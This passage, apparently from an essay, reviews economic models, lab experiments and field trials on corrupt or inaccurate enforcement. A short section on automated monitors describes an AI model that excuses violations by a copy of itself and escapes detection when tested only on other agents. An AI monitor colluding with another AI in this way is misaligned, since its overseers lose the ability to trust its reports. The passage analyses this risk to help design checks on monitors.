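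Their measure of welfare is offenders' gains minus the harm they do and the cost of enforcement. Bribes cancel out because the enforcer gains what the payer loses. Without enforcement, everyone commits the act, gaining $1,000 on average and doing $1,500 of harm, so welfare is −$500 per person.

| Enforcement | Detection rate | Gains deterred | People who violate | Welfare per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
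| None | 0 | None | 100% | −$500 |
| Corrupt, no controls on corruption | 11% | Below $539 | 73% | −$289 |
| Honest | 11% | Below $1,100 | 45% | −$98 |

Corruption eliminates about half of the deterrence and nearly half of the welfare gain. The enforcers in the second row take a bribe from every offender they catch and extort money from innocent people, yet society is still better off than with no enforcers. This holds even if extortion is counted as a harm instead of a transfer, because that adds only about $62 of harm per person.

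The result depends on the size of the bribe. Enforcement at this level costs $121 per person whether or not the enforcers are honest. If they could extract less than about 22% of the fine, and the state kept spending the same amount, society would be better off without them because the remaining deterrence would be worth less than it cost. A cheap monitor can therefore be worth running at a level of corruption that would make an expensive one wasteful.

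A higher fine can compensate for bribery if the fine can still be raised. In the earlier example, doubling the fine from $100 to $200 raises the bribe from $50 to $100, which restores the $40 threshold when there is no extortion. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the fine cannot be raised any further. They add that a higher fine would also expose innocent people to larger losses from extortion and framing, which matters if people dislike risk.

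### Fines for corruption and rewards for reporting

The state can instead try to catch corrupt enforcers. Suppose in our example a second authority uncovers one bribe in ten, cancels the payment, and fines the enforcer and the violator $100 each. Both still gain from a bribe, so bribery continues. But the violator bears part of the enforcer's risk as well as his own, so the threshold rises from $20 to $24. In another version of their article, Polinsky and Shavell give this as a reason to punish bribery even when the state can't eliminate it. They assume that the officials who look for bribes don't take bribes themselves, but those officials may be corrupt too.

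The state can also pay enforcers for each violation they report. An enforcer who would earn a $60 reward won't accept a bribe below $60. Without the second authority, the two sides would then settle on a bribe of $80, and the threshold would be $32. A reward of $100 would leave them nothing to bargain over.

The trouble is that the enforcer can also earn the reward by reporting an innocent person. If the second authority discovers one framing in ten, takes back the reward and fines the enforcer $100, framing pays whenever the reward exceeds about $11. With a one in ten chance of detection for bribes too, stopping bribery requires a reward of at least $80. No single reward can do both jobs:

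- An $11 reward prevents framing, and therefore extortion, because nobody has to pay off an enforcer who would lose by carrying out the threat. Bribery continues. The threshold is about $26.
- An $80 reward ends bribery, so offenders pay the full fine. Enforcers can now credibly threaten the innocent and extract about $76 each time. If an innocent person's risk is 12%, the threshold is about $31.

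The larger reward deters more violations in this example, but it costs people who comply about $9 on average. Polinsky and Shavell prove that the best reward in their model is always either the highest one that prevents framing or the lowest one that prevents bribery. A reward between those levels would be best only if it paid to waste money on detection, which the state would not do. In their $10,000 example, the best reward is $638. It stops framing, but enforcers still take bribes of $7,546. Together with fines for corruption, it improves welfare from −$289 to −$175. If enforcers are weaker bargainers and have fewer chances to frame people, the best reward rises to $9,600, and the state tolerates extortion to end bribery.

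Their most surprising result is that the state should punish bribery and framing as severely as it can but should not punish extortion. Under the $80 reward, an enforcer who gives up extortion reports the innocent person instead and collects the reward. The victim then loses $90 on average (a $100 fine, with a one in ten chance of getting it back) instead of $76, and the threshold falls from $31 to $29. A penalty too small to stop extortion doesn't help either, because it raises the total innocent people can expect to lose.

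This argument is sound within the model, but it assumes that enforcers can frame people without effort and that victims know which threats are real. Polinsky and Shavell point out that both assumptions may be false. If an enforcer has to work to create an opportunity for framing, penalising extortion makes that work less worthwhile. Some enforcers may also be bluffing, and a penalty would stop them without causing any framing. The lesson more likely to hold outside the model is that the best protection for innocent people is to make false accusations unprofitable, since extortion depends on the threat of them.

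### Paying enforcers to stay honest

The idea of deterring bribery by paying enforcers more than they could earn elsewhere and dismissing those who misbehave goes back to Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*. If the state discovers one bribe in ten and the enforcer keeps the money, a $50 bribe is tempting unless the job is worth at least $500 more than the next best one. Becker and Stigler also considered making enforcers post a bond, a sum of money they forfeit for misconduct.

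The wage premium has to be set for the largest bribe an enforcer is likely to be offered, so high wages are a poor defence against rare, serious violations. For an inspector who may one day be offered $50,000, the job must be worth $500,000 more than the alternative to make refusing worthwhile. If half of all bribes are detected, the premium falls to $100,000.

Becker and Stigler's more radical proposal is to let private enforcers compete to catch offenders and keep the fines. An enforcer who keeps the whole $100 fine has no reason to accept a $50 bribe. In *Corruption and Private Law Enforcement*, Garoupa and Klerman find that this reward can attract too much enforcement, because each catch pays so well. They also find that if the reward rises above the fine, enforcers can profit by paying people to commit offences and then reporting them. With a $120 reward and a $100 fine, the enforcer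 and the offender have $20 to share.

Competition among enforcers can prevent bribery even when the reward for reporting an offence is lower than the fine. In Garoupa and Klerman's model, a violator who bribes one enforcer gains nothing if others have the same evidence, because each can demand another bribe or report the offence. If only one enforcer has the evidence, competition doesn't prevent bribery.

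### When corruption spreads by imitation

The models discussed so far take the number of corrupt enforcers as given or assume that everyone calculates the best response. Evolutionary models start from a mix of strategies and let people copy whoever is doing better. They can show whether honest enforcement survives when corruption is profitable.

*Games of Corruption*, by Lee, Sigmund and colleagues, applies this approach to illegal logging. Two loggers share a forest. Logging legally costs a logger 0.5 and gives the other a benefit of 1, in arbitrary units. If both agree, they can hire an enforcer for 0.2 each, much as companies pay their own auditors. An honest enforcer charges illegal loggers a fine of 2, while a corrupt one takes a bribe of 0.2 instead.

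Three strategies matter. Some loggers agree to hire an enforcer and log legally whenever their partner agrees too. Others agree but log illegally anyway, and the rest refuse and log illegally. (Loggers who log legally even when their partner refuses always do worse and die out.) The table gives the payoffs to a logger whose partner is willing to hire an enforcer and log legally.

| Strategy | Honest enforcer | Corrupt enforcer |
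|---|---|---|
| Hire an enforcer and log legally | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hire an enforcer and log illegally | −1.2 | 0.6 |
| Refuse an enforcer | 0 | 0 |

Legal logging pays better than hiring an enforcer and cheating when the average penalty for cheating exceeds the cost of obeying the rule, which is 0.5. If *y* is the share of honest enforcers, this means 2*y* + 0.2(1 − *y*) > 0.5, or *y* > 1/6. Legal logging therefore spreads as long as fewer than five in six enforcers are corrupt.

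That figure is optimistic because it assumes enforcers detect every violation. If they detected only 40% of illegal logging, and loggers paid nothing for the rest, the honest share would have to exceed 58%. An enforcement system can still deter violations when it is either quite corrupt or quite inaccurate, but deterrence is much harder to maintain when it is both.

The share of honest enforcers changes, because enforcers also copy one another and corrupt ones earn more whenever somebody offers a bribe. Honest enforcers still survive, because corruption brings no extra income once all loggers obey the rule and offer no bribes, or once they all refuse to hire an enforcer. Lee and colleagues ran the model from 100 random starting points. In 72 runs, it settled on legal logging, with enough honest enforcers to sustain it. In the other 28, loggers stopped hiring enforcers and logged illegally.

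The bad outcome is the same as having no monitor, because loggers who get nothing for their fee stop paying it. Corrupt enforcement therefore doesn't leave them permanently worse off, as long as they are free to refuse to hire an enforcer. If they had to hire one, two illegal loggers facing a corrupt enforcer would each end up with −0.4, compared with zero if there were no enforcer.

Small changes among the enforcers can determine whether legal or illegal logging prevails. When Lee and colleagues let enforcers occasionally switch strategy at random, equally often in both directions, every starting point led to mostly legal logging, with about 45% of enforcers honest. When honest enforcers turned corrupt six times as often as the reverse, the honest share settled at about 13%, below the required sixth, and illegal logging took over. The researchers conclude that educating enforcers may do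 more good than educating loggers. Giving loggers information about which enforcers are corrupt also helped, even though loggers recognised a corrupt enforcer only about a third of the time. Good outcomes rose from 72 to 95 in 100.

Somebody usually has to pay to find out whether an enforcer is honest. *Social evolution leads to persistent corruption* (Lee, Iwasa and colleagues, 2019) models a game in which players can pay 0.1 to learn whether an umpire is honest before they agree to play. When most umpires are honest, players who skip the check save money, and other players copy them. Corrupt umpires then spread unnoticed, and cheating follows. Eventually players who check do better because they avoid corrupt umpires, who then lose more in fees than they gain in bribes. Honest umpires become common again, players stop checking, and the cycle repeats.

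In one simulation with 50 players and 10 umpires, honest umpires outnumbered corrupt ones by about two to one over time, though with repeated collapses. With larger populations or more expensive information, the swings can settle into a steady level of corruption. Checking umpires reduces corruption in this model, but that reduction removes the reason to keep checking.

### Punishers who break the rule themselves

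Some corrupt enforcers take no bribes but break the rule they enforce on others. An evolutionary model by Úbeda and Duéñez-Guzmán suggested that such enforcers can be useful, because they have a reason to keep everyone else cooperative. In *Evolving Righteousness in a Corrupt World*, Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin (2012) later asked when honest punishers can replace corrupt ones.

People meet in pairs and either cooperate or defect, which here means breaking the rule. They may also punish defectors, which lowers their own payoff by 0.2. An ordinary defector who meets a punisher loses *p*, and a corrupt punisher who meets another punisher loses *q*. People who cooperate without punishing give 0.01 to any punisher they meet, which could represent a small tax or slightly higher social status. The table below shows what the person in each row receives from meeting the person in each column, using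 the values from the paper's simulations.

| | Cooperator | Defector | Honest punisher | Corrupt punisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 2 | −1 | 1.99 | −1.01 |
| Defector | 4 | 0 | 4 − *p* | −*p* |
| Honest punisher | 2.01 | −1.2 | 2 | −1.2 |
| Corrupt punisher | 4.01 | −0.2 | 4 − *q* | −*q* − 0.2 |

Three outcomes can be stable, meaning that a few people trying something else won't upset them:

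- Universal defection is always stable, because a lone cooperator or punisher does worse than the defectors.
- Corrupt punishers can persist when *p* > *q* + 0.2, so that the penalty for an ordinary defector exceeds the full cost of punishing a corrupt punisher. If *q* is also above 0.81, cooperators survive alongside them.
- Honest punishers can persist when *p* and *q* are both above 2, which is what a person gains by defecting against a cooperator. They can also hold out when *q* is slightly lower, with a few corrupt punishers among them.

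Whether the corrupt outcome is better than universal defection depends on how harshly corrupt punishers treat one another. If *q* = 3 and *p* is above 3.2, the payoffs imply a population of about 52% cooperators and 48% corrupt punishers, with an average payoff of 0.56. That is better than the zero everyone gets under universal defection, but far below the 2 they get when all are honest punishers. If *q* = 1, only about 9% cooperate and the average payoff is −0.75, so the population would be better off with no punishers. The two outcomes break even when *q* is about 1.8.

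Replacing corrupt punishers requires narrowing the gap between the two penalties. Corruption becomes unstable once *p* is no longer greater than *q* + 0.2, and honest punishers may then take over if both penalties are severe. In simulations that started close to universal corruption, up to 80% of runs ended with honest punishers, and equal penalties worked best. Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin therefore advise against punishing corrupt enforcers much more harshly than everyone else. Populations that started with nearly everyone cooperating never reached honest punishment directly and ended in either defection or corruption.

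The tiny payment to punishers matters because it gives honest punishers an advantage over cooperators once defection has disappeared. Without it, the two do equally well, and honest punishers can dwindle by chance until defectors return. This is another version of the problem with the umpires, where enforcement that has worked for a while starts to look unnecessary.

Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin also cite evidence that corrupt societies have more crime, less trust and slower development, which they count against the idea that corruption supports cooperation. This evidence does suggest that honest enforcement is better than corrupt enforcement. But the comparison is between more and less corrupt societies, all of which have some enforcement, so it gives little indication of whether corrupt enforcement is better than none.

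### An enforcer that cannot take money

The 2019 umpire study lists favouritism among the forms of corruption, though its model covers only bribery. Favouritism matters more for a program, which has no use for money but could still be lenient toward the party it watches. For example, an AI model reviewing a copy's work would show favouritism if it tended to excuse what the copy did.

A favour costs the violator nothing, so it weakens deterrence more than a bribe does. In the example with a $100 sanction, the threshold is $30 if enforcers take $50 from half of the violators they catch, but $20 if they excuse that half for free, the same as with a detection rate of 20%. If they excuse everyone, the threshold falls to zero, compared with $20 under universal bribery. In the logging model, replacing bribes with free favours raises the required share of honest enforcers from one sixth to one quarter.

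Rewards, high wages and bonds make honesty worth more to an enforcer than a bribe, so they have no obvious equivalent for a program that doesn't want anything. Extortion is less of a worry for the same reason, although a biased monitor might still accuse somebody else to protect the party it favours. The remedies that carry over to automated monitors are adding enforcers with no tie to that party and checking the enforcer's honesty, even after a long run of good results.

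Those checks need to include violations by the favoured agent. A monitor could flag 40% of violations by strangers and none by the agent it favours. An operator who tested it only on strangers would measure a 40% detection rate, but the monitor would not deter the favoured agent if that agent knew of the favour.

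## What happens in experiments when the enforcer errs or is corrupt?

The models discussed so far assume that people weigh expected gains against expected losses. Experiments can test that assumption because the experimenter knows who broke the rule and can change one feature of the enforcer at a time. Most experiments compare a flawed enforcer with an honest or accurate one, and only a few include a group with no enforcer.

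### Enforcers who earn a bonus for punishing

Alam and Rai's first experiment found that paid enforcers made people less willing to share. Its 950 online participants all played the "dictator", the player with $20 to keep or split with a receiver. One group faced no punisher. The other four faced a punisher who could remove either $5 or $10 of the dictator's money, with or without a bonus for doing so, even if the dictator had shared. Dictators knew these rules before they chose, although the instructions avoided words such as "punish".

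Alam and Rai report what a receiver could expect to earn in each condition. Sharing always gives the receiver $10, so these earnings show how many dictators shared.

| Punisher | Receiver's average earnings | Dictators who shared |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5.84 | about 58% |
| Unpaid | $5.93 | about 59% |
| Paid | $4.87 | about 49% |

The drop from 58% to 49% would be fairly unusual if paid punishers had no effect (*p* = 0.03), but it isn't overwhelming evidence on its own. Pooled data from four experiments with 3,099 dictators leave little doubt that people share less when punishers are paid than when they are unpaid. But that comparison excludes the group with no punisher, so the finding that paid punishers are worse than none is based on much less data.

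In a second experiment, 668 people played twelve live rounds with changing partners. They played four rounds with no punisher, then four with each kind of punisher, paid and unpaid. Paid punishers earned five cents each time they removed money. Sharing fell during the first four rounds, held steady with unpaid punishers and dropped further with paid ones.

This result makes unpaid punishers look better, since sharing might have kept falling without them. Nobody played all twelve rounds without a punisher, so it's hard to tell how much of the later drop would have happened anyway. The comparison between paid and unpaid punishers is more reliable because half of the dictators met the paid ones first and half the unpaid ones.

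### Testing the deterrence formula

In the second experiment, Alam and Rai also recorded whom the punishers punished. If we treat keeping the whole $20 as the violation, *d* is the share of selfish dictators who lost money and *f* is the share of fair dictators who did. The table shows what these rates mean for a dictator who faces a $10 penalty.

| | No punisher | Unpaid punisher | Paid punisher |
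|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish dictators punished (*d*) | 0 | 51% | 72% |
| Fair dictators punished (*f*) | 0 | 8% | 23% |
| Average left after keeping the money | $20 | $14.90 | $12.80 |
| Average left after sharing | $10 | $9.20 | $7.70 |
| Cost of sharing | $10 | $5.70 | $5.10 |

The bonus made punishers more aggressive towards everyone, raising *d* by 21 percentage points but *f* by only 15. Under the (*d* − *f*)*s* condition, paid punishers should therefore deter slightly more selfishness than unpaid ones, and both should do better than no punisher. In the first experiment, paid punishers had the opposite effect, and unpaid ones had almost no effect even though they cut the cost of sharing nearly in half.

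A dictator who cares only about money would not share in any of these conditions. Keeping the money gains the dictator $10, and even a punisher who never makes a mistake can only cancel that gain. The people who shared had some other reason for giving up money. Still, more people should be willing to share when being fair costs them less.

The dictators in the first experiment also had to guess *d* and *f*, because they had not yet seen anyone punished. They may have expected a paid punisher to collect the bonus every time, whatever the dictators did. Both rates would then be 100%, and sharing would cost the full $10, as it does with no punisher. This would explain why paid punishers did no good, but not why they did harm. The formula gives harm only if dictators believe that paid punishers prefer to punish people who share, and punishers have no obvious reason to do that.

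### Motives and norms

Alam and Rai argue that punishment works partly by signaling to the dictator that people are expected to share, because someone who punishes without gaining from it seems to disapprove of selfishness. A bonus for punishing obscures this signal, since the punisher may only want the money. The dictator can then no longer count on fair treatment in return for sharing, and may conclude that everyone in the game is trying to earn as much as possible.

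Some direct evidence supports the last step. Alam and Rai asked 403 people to imagine playing the game with either a paid or an unpaid punisher. With a paid punisher, 72% thought the game was about maximising earnings rather than reaching a fair outcome, compared with 53% with an unpaid one. They trusted paid punishers only slightly less than unpaid ones, and that difference could be due to chance.

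A third experiment tested whether a punisher could repair the damage by behaving well. Alam and Rai told 994 dictators that they were playing eight rounds with a paid or an unpaid punisher, but a program made the decisions. It took $10 from every dictator who kept the money and nothing from those who shared, so *d* was 100% and *f* was zero. Dictators ended each round with $10 whether or not they shared, so sharing cost them nothing. Sharing increased over the rounds in both groups, but the gap between the groups remained.

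Alam and Rai take this as evidence that the damage comes from the message and not from anything the punisher does. The test is weaker than it looks, because a dictator who keeps the money every round sees only that keeping it leads to a penalty, which would also happen with a punisher who takes money from everybody. Dictators had to share to find out that sharing was safe, so those who most distrusted the paid punisher were the least likely to learn they were wrong. The experiment also had no group without a punisher, so it doesn't show whether even a perfect paid punisher is better than none.

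In a fourth experiment, with 1,011 dictators, some learned in advance that the punisher could act only against people who kept everything. This rule increased sharing with both kinds of punisher, but the increase was larger with paid punishers, and the gap between the two disappeared. Again, nobody played without a punisher. The rule removes the risk of unfair punishment, but dictators also learn from it what the game's designers consider unfair, and Alam and Rai acknowledge that their experiments don't separate these effects.

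A simpler explanation is that people hate being punished after doing the right thing. Without a punisher, a dictator who shares evenly ends up with $10, the same as the receiver. If a punisher takes that $10, the dictator has nothing and the receiver still has $10. Someone who is happy to split the money evenly may not want to risk that, even though keeping the money brings a higher risk of punishment. False alarms would then do more damage than the formula implies, because they would put people off complying even if *d* rose by the same amount. This explanation fits the first and fourth experiments without assuming that messages play any role.

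The experiments also have narrower limits. All the participants lived in the United States, most of the games had small stakes, and no law or agreement required dictators to share. But Alam and Rai reproduced the basic result of the first experiment in a public goods game, so that result doesn't depend entirely on the dictator's unusual position.

### The enforcers that people choose

Alam and Rai let 399 receivers choose which kind of punisher their dictators would face, and told them to choose whatever would earn them the most. Of these, 42.5% chose a paid punisher, 33% chose no punisher and 24.5% chose an unpaid one. Most of those who chose a paid punisher also chose the $10 penalty. Receivers earned $4.73 on average with that combination, almost 20% less than they earned with no punisher.

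The mistake seems to come from applying a simple version of the deterrence model. When Alam and Rai described the game to 286 other people, 85% expected a punisher to increase sharing, and 63% expected receivers to earn more if the punisher was paid. Among participants who imagined being receivers, 78% thought dictators cared more about money than fair treatment, compared with 49% of those who imagined being dictators.

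Receivers, like the managers who buy a monitoring system, benefit from compliance but are never monitored themselves, so their enthusiasm for a monitor is weak evidence that it works.

### Corrupt police compared with no police

An experiment on bribery supported a more favourable conclusion about flawed enforcers. In *Corrupt police*, Abbink, Ryvkin and Serra (2020) had participants acting as citizens choose whether to obey a law or break it and harm others in their group. Police officers saw each citizen's choice and could fine those who broke the law. In some groups, officers could also extort bribes from any citizen, including those who had obeyed. A baseline group had no police.

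Crime was substantially lower with police than without them, even when the police were corrupt. Corrupt officers could demand money from anyone, but they mostly targeted people who had broken the law, so the bribes worked much like fines. The bribery models predict this when extortion of the innocent is limited.

The 2018 working paper by Abbink, Ryvkin and Serra also tested two ways of rewarding officers for the performance of the police as a whole, without monitoring individual officers. Both led officers to focus their demands for bribes more on people who broke the law, and one reduced crime moderately.

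It is not clear why corrupt police helped while Alam and Rai's paid punishers did harm. Accurate targeting can't fully explain the difference, since the paid punishers also punished selfish players about three times as often as fair ones. The size of the penalty may matter. In Alam and Rai's game, no penalty could make sharing more profitable than keeping the money, so punishers could influence only people who already cared about fairness, and those people may be especially sensitive to a punisher's motives. When a penalty exceeds the gain from breaking a rule, selfish people also have a reason to comply, whatever they think of the enforcer. It may also matter that breaking the law in the police experiment harmed other people, while a dictator who kept $20 only failed to help someone. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

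### Bribery compared with honest punishment

Other bribery experiments have an enforcer in every group. Muthukrishna (2018), in *Corruption, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Prosocial Institutions*, discusses one that he and three colleagues published in 2017. They had 274 people in Canada play a public goods game in groups of four to seven. Each player received ten points a round and decided how much to put in the shared pot. A leader, chosen at random each round, could spend tax money on punishing the others.

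In the bribery version, players could also offer points to the leader. For each player, the leader then chose whether to accept the bribe, punish the player or do nothing. Allowing bribes reduced average contributions by 25%, or 1.4 points a round, which implies a fall from about 5.6 points to 4.2.

No group played without a leader, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a leader who takes bribes is better than none. Muthukrishna notes that people in Western countries typically start by contributing about half their money, and that contributions fall to zero when nobody can punish. An average of 4.2 points out of ten might be an improvement on having no leader, but contributions that start at five points and shrink slowly could average almost as much over ten rounds, so the comparison is too rough to settle the question.

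*Corruption, norm enforcement and cooperation*, by Buffat and Senn, reports a similar loss of 30% when players can bribe the punishing authority. Low contributors used bribes to placate the authority. This figure also measures the loss from bribery rather than the benefit of having a bribable authority.

Giving leaders more power made bribery worse in Muthukrishna's experiment. Weak leaders could remove one point from a player for each tax point they spent, and strong leaders could remove three. When the pot paid poorly, strong leaders obtained higher contributions than weak ones if bribery was impossible, but lower contributions if it was possible. Strong leaders also had about twice the odds of accepting a bribe that weak leaders had. Each point in the pot returned only 0.3 or 0.6 points to the leader, depending on the group, so a leader powerful enough to demand payment could earn more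 from bribes than from the pot.

The researchers then tried to reduce corruption through transparency. Under partial transparency, players could see how much the leader had put in the pot. Under full transparency, they could also see everyone's contributions and bribes, without names, and how the leader responded. The table shows the results converted to approximate points per player per round.

| Return on the pot | Leader | Loss from bribery | Change with partial transparency | Change with full transparency |
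|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Weak | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Low | Strong | 1.7 | 0 | +1.5 |
| High | Weak | 1.3 | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| High | Strong | 1.9 | +0.4 | +1.0 |

Full transparency recovered more than half of the loss in three of the four settings, and nearly all of it where strong leaders managed a pot with a low return. Transparency backfired only when the pot had a low return and players saw just a weak leader's contribution. The study's title is a warning that anti-corruption strategies may backfire, but the harm in this case was about a third of a point out of ten.

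Muthukrishna's explanation is that transparency shows people what others are doing. If leaders contribute little and can't punish anyone effectively, players learn that contributing is a bad idea. If players see the size of other people's bribes, they may just learn the going rate. Checking on enforcers is therefore more useful when somebody can act on the findings.

### Protecting people who obey the rule

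The leaders in Muthukrishna's experiment could take bribes from generous contributors as well as from others. Freidin, Schmelz and Fischbacher (2023) separated these two kinds of bribery in *Cooperation, Bribery, and the Rule of Law*. They put 244 students in Argentina into groups of three citizens and one official, who played together for twenty rounds. Each citizen received 20 points a round to keep or put in the pot, and the official could then deduct points as punishment.

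The researchers varied two rules. In half of the arrangements, citizens could offer the official a five-point bribe, and an official who accepted it could not punish that citizen in the same round. The second rule, protection, limited the official's deduction to the number of points the citizen had held back from the pot, so full contributors could be punished only in arrangements without it. Every group had an official, so this experiment also compares enforcers only with each other.

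With protection and no bribery, citizens contributed about ten points on average. Contributions were similar when the researchers either allowed bribery or removed the protection, but fell by almost four points, or nearly 40%, when they did both.

The officials' behavior helps explain why. Citizens who contributed less than their group's average offered bribes about three quarters of the time, with or without protection. Those who contributed at least the average offered bribes 33% of the time with protection and 56% without. Without protection, these higher contributors lost about 4.5 points a round to punishment when they offered no bribe and 0.2 when they offered one.

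The bribe cost five points if the official accepted it, so on average it saved a higher contributor little or nothing and mostly provided certainty. Bribery also made contributing less worthwhile, as the rough totals below show. The totals combine punishment and bribes, and they slightly overstate the losses because they count every bribe offered as paid.

| | Loss per round, higher contributors | Loss per round, lower contributors | Gap |
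|---|---|---|---|
| Bribery with protection | 2.6 | 6.9 | 4.3 |
| Bribery without protection | 4.9 | 7.9 | 3.0 |

Without protection, everyone loses more, but losses rise more for higher contributors than for lower ones. The gap between the two groups' losses shrinks, and contributions fall. The deterrence formula correctly predicts the direction of this change, unlike in Alam and Rai's experiment. Contributors' losses also nearly double, which would discourage anyone who particularly dislikes unfair punishment.

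Bribery did no harm when contributors had protection, even though low contributors could still pay to escape punishment. This result surprised Freidin and colleagues. Compared with citizens in the groups with protection and no bribery, citizens who offered bribes contributed about four points less, while those who offered none contributed about 3.5 points more, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. But contributions fell by between 0.15 and 0.19 points a round in the groups with bribery, including the protected ones, and showed no clear decline in the groups without it. Over a longer game, protection might only have delayed the damage.

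### Honest mistakes

Enforcers with good intentions can also leave a group worse off if they act on inaccurate information. Ambrus and Greiner (2011), in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, studied long public goods games in which group members could pay to punish one another. When everyone saw accurate reports of what the others had done, harsher punishment increased contributions and left people with more money, even after subtracting the cost of punishing.

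In another version, a player who had contributed had a 10% chance of appearing to the others not to have contributed. Groups with a standard form of punishment ended up with significantly less money than groups that could not punish, even in the long run. A much harsher form led to more cooperation, but according to the published version of *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment* (2012), the benefit only made up for the cost of the punishment, so those groups earned roughly as much as groups that could not punish.

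This is one of the few direct comparisons between inaccurate enforcement and none, and the result is bad for enforcement, worse than the deterrence formula implies. If free riders are always detected, a 10% false-alarm rate reduces *d* − *f* from 1 to 0.9, which weakens deterrence by only a tenth.

The formula leaves out the money that punishment destroys and the base rate of free riding. Punishing takes money from both the punisher and the person punished, so a group can contribute more and still become poorer. The base rate matters because false accusations make up a larger share of all accusations as behavior improves. If 90 out of 100 players contribute, about 9 of them will wrongly appear to be free riders, alongside only 10 real ones. A group that punishes everyone who looks guilty will then punish almost as many contributors as free riders.

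People could avoid much of this harm by punishing less when they are unsure, but they often don't. In *Punishment despite Reasonable Doubt*, Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni (2010) report that people remained very willing to punish even when they had reason to doubt reports about others' contributions. In this experiment and in Ambrus and Greiner's, inaccurate reports led to much more punishment of the wrong people, which reduced or even reversed the benefits of allowing punishment.

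Outsiders may punish more carefully than members of the group. In *Proof beyond a reasonable doubt*, Baumann and Friehe studied a game in which one player could take money from another, and a third player decided whether to punish on uncertain evidence. How often the third players punished depended on the quality of the evidence but not on the size of the penalty, so Baumann and Friehe found no sign of the reluctance to impose severe punishments that Becker attributed to judges and juries.

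Potential takers in that experiment responded strongly to the chance of punishment but not to its size. Alam and Rai also found no difference between $5 and $10 penalties, although Ambrus and Greiner's harsher punishment raised cooperation. The evidence that harsher punishment can make up for inaccuracy is therefore mixed, even without considering the harm to people who are wrongly punished.

Enforcement can also fail because it rarely happens. Sousa (2010) made enforcement uncertain in a public goods game and found that sanctions did not promote cooperation when the chance of enforcement was low. He concludes that people need to see punishment happen before they fear it. This fits the idea that misses weaken deterrence, but it also suggests that a small risk of punishment may not deter some people at all, whereas the formula predicts a small effect.

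Most of these results on inaccurate information come from groups whose members punish one another, while an automated monitor is closer to a single enforcer. In *Monopolizing sanctioning power under noise eliminates perverse punishment*, Fischer and colleagues (2016) gave one person the sole power to punish in a 30-round game where players again had imperfect information about one another. This ended perverse punishment, in which people punish those who cooperate, but did not increase cooperation. A single enforcer may therefore punish the wrong people less, but it still relies on the same unreliable reports.

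## Does imperfect enforcement work outside the laboratory?

Laboratory games are short, and players can do little except obey the rule or break it. Outside the laboratory, people have months to study an enforcer. They can hide what they do, move it elsewhere or put pressure on whoever applies the penalty. A few field trials have assigned enforcement at random and compared the results with a group that had little or no enforcement, so they show how much of the benefit remains outside the laboratory.

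### Cameras for teachers

Seva Mandir, a charity in the Indian state of Rajasthan, runs village schools with one teacher each, so a school closes whenever its teacher is absent. In August 2003, teachers were absent 44% of the time. In *Incentives Work*, Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2011) studied the charity's attempt to reduce absences with cameras in 57 randomly chosen schools.

A pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day, and the camera stamped each picture with a time and date that the teacher couldn't alter. A day counted if the pictures were at least five hours apart and each showed at least eight children. The teacher earned 500 rupees for the first ten days of the month and 50 rupees for each further day, so 20 days' work paid 1,000 rupees (about $23). Teachers in 56 comparison schools earned a flat 1,000 rupees. Seva Mandir could dismiss them for repeated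 absence but dismissed nobody during the study.

The researchers measured attendance separately, with one unannounced visit a month to every school. Over 30 months, teachers were absent 21% of the time in schools with cameras and 42% in schools without. Teachers with cameras were no less likely to be teaching when the school was open. After a year, their pupils' test scores were a modest 0.17 standard deviations higher.

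The system made mistakes. A teacher who turned up but found only seven pupils lost credit for the day, which is a false alarm, and a teacher who reported a broken camera got credit without proof of attendance. The scheme halved absence despite these mistakes.

The trial changed monitoring and pay together, so the raw comparison can't separate their effects, but the pay rule offers a way to do so. A teacher who has worked only a few days by the end of the month can't get past ten days, so coming in earns nothing extra. On the first of the next month, the count restarts and each day may again add to the teacher's pay. The camera is in use on both dates, so a change in attendance between them reflects the money. Duflo and colleagues used this kind of variation to estimate how strongly teachers respond to pay, and found that the response could explain the whole difference between the two groups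 of schools. With the bonus set to zero, their model came close to predicting attendance in the comparison schools, whose data they had not used to build it. The camera apparently had little effect beyond making the pay rule enforceable.

### Time stamps for nurses

*Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) reports what happened when Seva Mandir then tried something similar with government nurses in the same district. Three times a day, nurses at randomly chosen health centres had to sign a register and stamp it with a locked machine that recorded the time and date. Seva Mandir collected the registers, but the government's health administration decided the penalties. A nurse absent for more than half the monitored days in a month would lose pay for each recorded absence, and a second such month would mean suspension.

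In the main part of the trial, Seva Mandir monitored nurses who worked alone at 33 centres, on Mondays only, and left 39 similar centres unmonitored. From May to October 2006, unannounced Monday visits found the nurse present 59% of the time at monitored centres and 30% at unmonitored ones. From November to June, nurses were present 43% of the time at both groups of centres. The size of the early gain is uncertain because there were few visits, but a separate trial at centres with two nurses also showed an early gain, which had disappeared by the following summer.

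The machines' records explain what happened. Nurses came to work less and less, yet the number of recorded absences did not rise, because two other entries in the register grew instead:

- Machine problems became more common. A nurse with a broken machine didn't have to stamp until she had a new one, and she couldn't get a new one unless she was at the centre to meet the person delivering it. Some machines looked as if somebody had thrown them at a wall.
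- Exempt days also increased. Nurses could miss a day for official duties such as meetings or surveys, and their supervisors were responsible for checking these claims. The number of meetings had not gone up, but claims of work in the field had, and nobody could verify those.

Exemptions were especially damaging because of the 50% rule. Suppose Seva Mandir monitors a nurse on 12 days in a month and she misses 8. That is more than half, so she loses 8 days' pay. If her supervisor excuses just 2 of those days, her recorded absences fall to 6, exactly half, and she loses nothing, even though the machine detected every absence. Under the teachers' pay rule, a teacher who had worked between ten and twenty days would have gained only 100 rupees from two excused absences.

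Banerjee and colleagues think the local health officials wanted to avoid conflict. The head of the district had backed the scheme, so the officials could hardly refuse it, but they also had to deal with the nurses' complaints. Granting exemptions let them follow the rules on paper without punishing anyone.

### What the two trials have in common, and what they don't

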